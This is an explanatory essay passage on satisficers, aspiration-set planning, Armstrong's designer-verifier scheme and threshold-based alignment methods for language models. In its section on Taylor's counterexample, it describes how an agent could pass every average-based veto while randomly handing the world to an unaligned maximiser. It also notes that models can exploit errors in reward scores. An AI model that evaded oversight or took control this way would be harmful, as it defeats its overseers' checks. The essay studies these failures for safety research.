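A quantilizer is restrained by staying close to behaviour that people already trust. Another way to restrain an agent is to have it aim for a score with an upper limit as well as a lower one. A plan to make a million paperclips meets a target of at least nine, which is why a satisficer can accept a maximiser as its successor. The plan would fail if the target were between nine and eleven.

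### A limit above and a limit below

Armstrong described such an agent in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*. His "doubly bounded satisficer" has a utility U and two limits, q and r, and accepts any policy for which

q ≤ E(U) ≤ r

In general, the agent won't turn itself into a maximiser of U, because that might push the average above r, or into a minimiser, because that might push it below q. Armstrong did not think the design was useful in itself, but he wanted to see how such an agent would behave.

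If the agent knows exactly what every policy will produce, it picks one whose utility lies between the limits. Armstrong noted that it could equally become a maximiser of a different score, which is 1 when U is within the limits and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the outcome depends on chance. The agent sees two random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and receives whichever it chooses as its utility. Choosing at random gives an average utility of 1/2, and always taking the higher number gives 2/3. Let the limits q and r lie just below and just above a target.

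| Target | A policy that meets it |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | Choose at random |
| 2/3 | Always take the higher number |
| 25/48 | Take the higher number if both exceed 1/2, otherwise choose at random |

With a target of 2/3, the agent has to maximise, because no other policy has an average that high. Armstrong treats this as an artefact of the numbers. But a designer who sets the range at the top of what is achievable will also get a maximiser, whether or not the range has an upper limit.

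The post gives the average of the third policy as 19/48, which is a slip. Both numbers exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the higher one then averages 5/6, where the post has 1/3. Half the time one number is above 1/2 and the other below, and a random choice averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter both are below, and the average is 1/4. The total is

¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48

or about 0.52. To average only 19/48, the agent would have to do worse than chance, for example by deliberately taking the lower number five times in eight and choosing at random otherwise.

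The slip doesn't affect Armstrong's point that no natural utility function would lead a maximiser to follow the third policy. The policy tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.9, and also between 0.4 and 0.6. A maximiser would do this only if it valued all three equally, yet the policy always takes 0.9 over 0.6.

Other policies also meet this target. The agent could roll an eight-sided die before seeing the numbers, maximise fully if it rolls a one, and otherwise choose at random. Its average would be ⅛ × 2/3 + ⅞ × ½, which is also 25/48. An upper limit on the average therefore restricts how often the agent maximises but doesn't rule out maximising.

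The agent may also prefer not to know things. Suppose its target is 1/2 and the two numbers turn out to be 0.8 and 0.9. Choosing at random was a good plan before it looked, but now neither number is close to the target. Armstrong pointed out that information can't hurt an agent that can modify itself first, since it can make itself ignore what it learns; an agent that can't do this might avoid looking at the numbers.

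A target with a gap in it makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent accepts an average below 0.2 or above 0.8, and will get 0.1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0.9 if it lands tails. Either result is acceptable after the flip, but the average before the flip is 0.5, which falls in the gap.

### Aspiration sets

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, by Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver, develops the idea of a target range into a planning algorithm. The user chooses several measures of what happens, which need not be things the user wants to increase. The agent must make the expected totals of all the measures fall inside a region called the aspiration set.

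In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for no more than €1 each. If o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the cost in euros, the aspiration set contains every combination for which

o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10.

The agent never combines fruit and money into one number, so nobody has to decide how many euros an orange is worth. Aspiration sets could also express the suggestion in *Defining a limited satisficer* that an AI system should learn what variables people care about and keep them within their usual range. Somebody, or the system itself, would still have to identify the variables.

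The region has to be convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This excludes targets with gaps.

The algorithm assumes that the world has a finite number of states, no state can recur, and the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. Working backwards from the end, it computes a "feasibility set" for every state and action, which is the set of expected totals the agent can still achieve from there. With only one measure, this set is the interval from the lowest possible expected total to the highest.

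The agent then works forwards. Suppose a machine has to average nine paperclips. If it bends wire, it can average between 2 and 4, depending on what it does later, and if it orders from a shop, it can average between 12 and 20. Neither interval contains nine, so the machine aims for the nearest point in each, which is 4 or 12, and chooses between them at random. If p is the probability of ordering,

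12p + 4(1 − p) = 9, so p = 5/8.

If a third action, such as visiting a warehouse, had an interval from 6 to 15, the machine could choose it with certainty and keep its target of 9.

After an action, the machine has to adjust its target to its new state. Suppose the warehouse is equally likely to end up poorly stocked or well stocked, with an interval from 4 to 10 in the first case and from 8 to 20 in the second. The machine's earlier target of nine was a third of the way from 6 to 15, so it aims a third of the way up the new interval. That makes its target 6 if the warehouse is poorly stocked and 12 if it is well stocked, which still averages nine. Unlike the gambler who needed $100, the machine lowers its target after bad luck, so it has no reason to take desperate measures.

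If the target is a range, the machine shifts the range to the new interval and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. Suppose the instruction is to average at least nine, so the target for visiting the warehouse runs from 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

| Warehouse | Achievable averages | New midpoint | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly stocked | 4 to 10 | 8 | 6 to 10 |
| Well stocked | 8 to 20 | 16 | 13 to 19 |

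In the well-stocked warehouse, the machine could average 20, but its target now has an upper limit of 19. Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that begins as a satisficer can acquire an upper limit in this way, and so avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. Armstrong's 2011 satisficer, by contrast, was liable to move towards maximising.

With more measures, the feasibility sets can have complicated shapes, so the algorithm replaces each with a simpler shape that fits inside it. For two measures, this is a triangle whose corners are the expected totals of three fixed policies. The agent picks one action by any method, then picks others that lie towards the corners to bring the average back within the target if the first action would move it outside. It gives the first action as much probability as the target allows. The paper proves that the agent will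 meet any target that starts inside the simpler shape, provided its model of the world is correct.

### Meeting an average with extremes

The guarantee covers only the average. A machine that has a one-in-a-million chance of making nine million paperclips, and otherwise makes none, also averages nine. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer has the same weakness.

Dima and colleagues therefore suggest several criteria for choosing among the actions that meet the target, one of which is low variance. Mixing 4 and 12 paperclips as above gives a standard deviation of 3.9, whereas the nine-million gamble gives 9,000. Calculating the variance properly requires knowing how the agent will act later, but the agent can roughly limit it by choosing actions whose targets are close to its current one.

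A second criterion is a low "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. The measure is the largest possible entropy of the sequence of future states. If H(s) is the disordering potential of state s and H(s, a) is the value after action a, then

H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a))

where the sum covers all the actions. If actions have certain results, this is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. A machine that can enter any of three rooms, each with ten possible endings, has 30 futures and a disordering potential of 3.4. A machine that has switched itself off has one future and a potential of zero.

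This criterion discourages the agent from gaining a kind of power, but it is open to Thorstad's objection about counting outcomes. An agent that could only count sheep, in a million different orders, would have a potential of 13.8 and would look far more dangerous than the machine with three rooms.

A third criterion is to stay close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. The default policy resembles a quantilizer's base distribution, but this criterion discourages unusual actions without strictly limiting them.

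Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these measures, since that would make the agent an optimiser again and expose every flaw in the measure. They suggest combining the measures into a weighted sum, the penalty g(a), and choosing each candidate action with a probability proportional to exp(−βg(a)). If β is 1, an action with a penalty of 1 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a penalty of 3. They also think randomness is itself a safeguard, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That depends on which actions are available, because if most of the adequate ones involve gaining power, as in Turner's examples, a random choice usually will too.

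The paper's experiments, on small randomly generated environments, measured how quickly the algorithm finds the fixed policies it needs. They did not test whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

### A designer and a verifier

All these criteria require somebody to say which side effects matter. In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tried to avoid this by having two agents with conflicting goals agree on the design of a third. He wanted the third agent to give little help to anything maximising its utility and little resistance to anything minimising it.

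The first agent, the designer, wants to maximise u − v, where u is the task, such as making a paperclip, and v is some other goal. The designer doesn't know what u and v are, only that u has an upper limit that is easy to reach. It can affect the world only by designing a satisficer, which will receive u later.

The second agent, the verifier, wants to maximise εu + v, where ε is a small positive number. It can veto the design, and when deciding, it assumes that it will later be free to pursue v across the whole world. It therefore objects to any design that would get in the way of this.

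Let Δu and Δv be the changes the satisficer would make to the expected values of u and v. The designer wants Δu − Δv to be positive, and the verifier wants εΔu + Δv to be positive. Suppose ε is 0.01 and u is 1 if there is at least one paperclip.

| What the satisficer would do | Δu | Δv | Designer's gain | Verifier's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a paperclip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | built |
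| Make a paperclip and seize a continent to guard it | 1 | −50 | 51 | −49.99 | vetoed |
| Make a paperclip and greatly advance v | 1 | 50 | −49 | 50.01 | not proposed |

The satisficer therefore can't help or hinder v much. Since the designer doesn't know v, Armstrong hoped it would have to produce something with little effect on almost any goal. The verifier would also solve the problem of the pink car, because extra precautions use up resources that the verifier would use for v.

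In the comments on *Creating a satisficer*, one reader asked why the designer would not propose a satisficer with a target of 10³⁰ paperclips. Armstrong replied that u has a low limit from the start, so a large target would gain the designer nothing. If u were unlimited, the designer might be tempted to build a maximiser of u and count on the verifier gaining enough from it to accept.

Another objection was that the design prevents great benefits as well as great harms. The commenter imagined a robot that would deliver one less piece of mail to save one pedestrian from a truck, but not to save two, because the veto would have blocked a robot that helpful. Armstrong accepted that someone who hated Bob could veto every plan that helped Bob. He thought this was reasonable because v is unknown and probably nasty, so the satisficer should not move it much in either direction.

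The same commenter thought the design was trying to "extract useful work out of ignorance". If the designer's list of possible goals leaves out what people care about, uncertainty about which listed goal is right won't protect them. Armstrong agreed that he was trying to get work out of ignorance, and argued that killing many people would disrupt many goals, even if none of those goals assigned any value to human life.

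A simpler proposal in the comments does without the two agents. It maximises

E[u] − (E[v] − v₀)²

where v₀ is the expected value of v if the agent does nothing. The designer can add a similar penalty for each of many other goals. Changing the expected value of v by 0.1 then costs only 0.01, while changing it by 10 costs 100.

### Taylor's counterexample

Jessica Taylor, who also proposed quantilizers, doubted in the comments that leaving many goals unaffected would protect people. If none of the goals resembled human values, an agent might destroy everything people care about without changing the expected value of any goal. For example, lobotomising everyone would not change the expected value of goals stated without reference to minds. Armstrong replied that it would change their expected value indirectly, because lobotomised people can't resist and an agent pursuing almost any v would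 therefore find its task much easier.

Taylor accepted this but found a way around it. The designer could work out what each goal's expected value would be if the designer did nothing, for instance from the probabilities that agents with various goals will eventually control the world. The designer could then have the satisficer pick a goal at random and hand the world to an agent that maximises it, with each goal's chance of being picked set so that almost every goal keeps the same expected value.

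To put numbers on this, suppose v will be 100 if an agent that maximises v takes over, −100 if an agent that minimises it takes over, and 20 on average if the satisficer does nothing. If the satisficer puts the maximiser in charge with probability 0.6 and the minimiser with probability 0.4, the average is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

Neither the designer nor the verifier loses anything on average, yet something is certain to take over the world, and its goal most likely has little to do with human values. The squared penalty in the simpler proposal is zero here too, because it also depends only on the average. Armstrong had suggested combining the goals with a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the goals that do worst, but this doesn't help when every goal's average stays the same.

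Taylor suggested that the list of goals might have to reflect the probabilities of who will control the future, in the hope that human values are likely enough to count. That would bring back some of the work of specifying values that Armstrong wanted to avoid. Armstrong did not reply in the exchange.

Taylor had also proposed giving a veto to both an agent that maximises εu + v and one that maximises εu − v. Together they would require

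−εΔu ≤ Δv ≤ εΔu

which limits help as tightly as harm. Since Δv is still an average, the random takeover would pass this test as well.

### Thresholds in language models

Language models are too complicated for anyone to list exactly which targets are feasible. Stating a target in the prompt also does not ensure that a model keeps to it, as the runs by Pihlakas and Kuriakose showed. Recent methods instead enforce thresholds while training the model or selecting its words. Most of them maximise one score, such as helpfulness, and require another, such as harmlessness, to be good enough.

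*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach directly from Simon. Its method, SITAlign, leaves the model unchanged. Before the model adds each word or part of a word, SITAlign considers ten candidates and estimates how the finished response would score on each measure. It then favours candidates that improve the main score, and gives the other measures more weight when they are at risk of missing their thresholds.

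To find a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers generated 20 responses to each test prompt and scored them with a separate model on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified more than 90 per cent of the responses that scored at least −12 as harmless, so they set the threshold at −12.

To test SITAlign against an earlier method that maximises a weighted combination of the scores, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each method's responses with those of a baseline model. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent better than the earlier method's, and it won or tied on harmlessness half the time, as required. In a second task, which had a threshold for humour, helpfulness improved by about 10 per cent.

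The earlier method scored higher on the measures that had thresholds. SITAlign therefore gained helpfulness by giving up harmlessness beyond the required level. This trade is good only if that level is high enough, and up to one in ten responses that scored above the threshold were not harmless. When the researchers raised the threshold, the win rate for harmlessness rose slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. They leave open whether the method would stop a model from exploiting errors in its scores. Helpfulness has no threshold, so SITAlign can still favour responses that exploit errors in that score.

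Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how a threshold can determine the size of a penalty. Let r be a response's helpfulness and c its harmfulness. Their method, LARA, seeks the highest average r for which the average c is no more than a limit τ, while also penalising large departures from the original model. They prove that this is equivalent to scoring each response by

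r − λc

for a suitable λ. An agent that penalises side effects in this way normally needs somebody to guess λ. LARA finds it by testing values on a small set of prompts until the average harm just meets the limit.

For one version of Llama, a small open model, the resulting λ was 0.6. A response with a helpfulness of 5 and a harmfulness of 4 then scores 2.6, so it ranks below a harmless response with a helpfulness of 3. Smaller values of λ made the chosen responses too harmful on average, and larger values made them needlessly unhelpful.

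Specialised scoring models rated LARA best at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that leave the model unchanged, although a method that retrains the model did better. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. This explanation is plausible, but the benefit still appeared clearly only on the kind of scores LARA was built to balance.

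Both methods put their limit on an average, so a model can meet it even if some of its responses are extreme. For example, two responses that score 0 for harmlessness and one that scores −36 average −12. Testing whether a model meets the limit also takes data, because a sample of responses may make the model look safer than it is.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) deal with the sampling problem by testing the trained model on held-out prompts. They calculate an upper confidence bound on its average harm and accept the model only if the bound is within the limit. Suppose the limit is zero, the harm scores of the test responses average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence.

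| Test responses | Upper bound on average harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | rejected |
| 1,000 | −0.10 | accepted |

If the model fails, the program reports "No Solution Found" and leaves the decision to a person, who might go back to the original model. The bare satisficing rule made no such allowance for failure. In tests on three small language models, the method produced, with high probability, models that were safe by its measure of harm.

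The limit still applies only to average harmfulness. If 99 per cent of responses have a harmfulness of −1 and 1 per cent have a harmfulness of 99, the average is zero and meets the limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead limits the whole distribution of harm. The trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. If the reference model exceeds 50 in one response out of 1,000, a trained model that does so in one out of 100 fails, whatever its average. Designers can also give more weight to the worst responses.

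In the researchers' tests, models trained this way were about as helpful as models trained with a limit on average harm, and they were less harmful, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A satisficer limited this way could not make up for a rare disaster by being slightly safer the rest of the time, as long as the measure of harm counted the disaster as harmful and the reference model was less likely to cause it.
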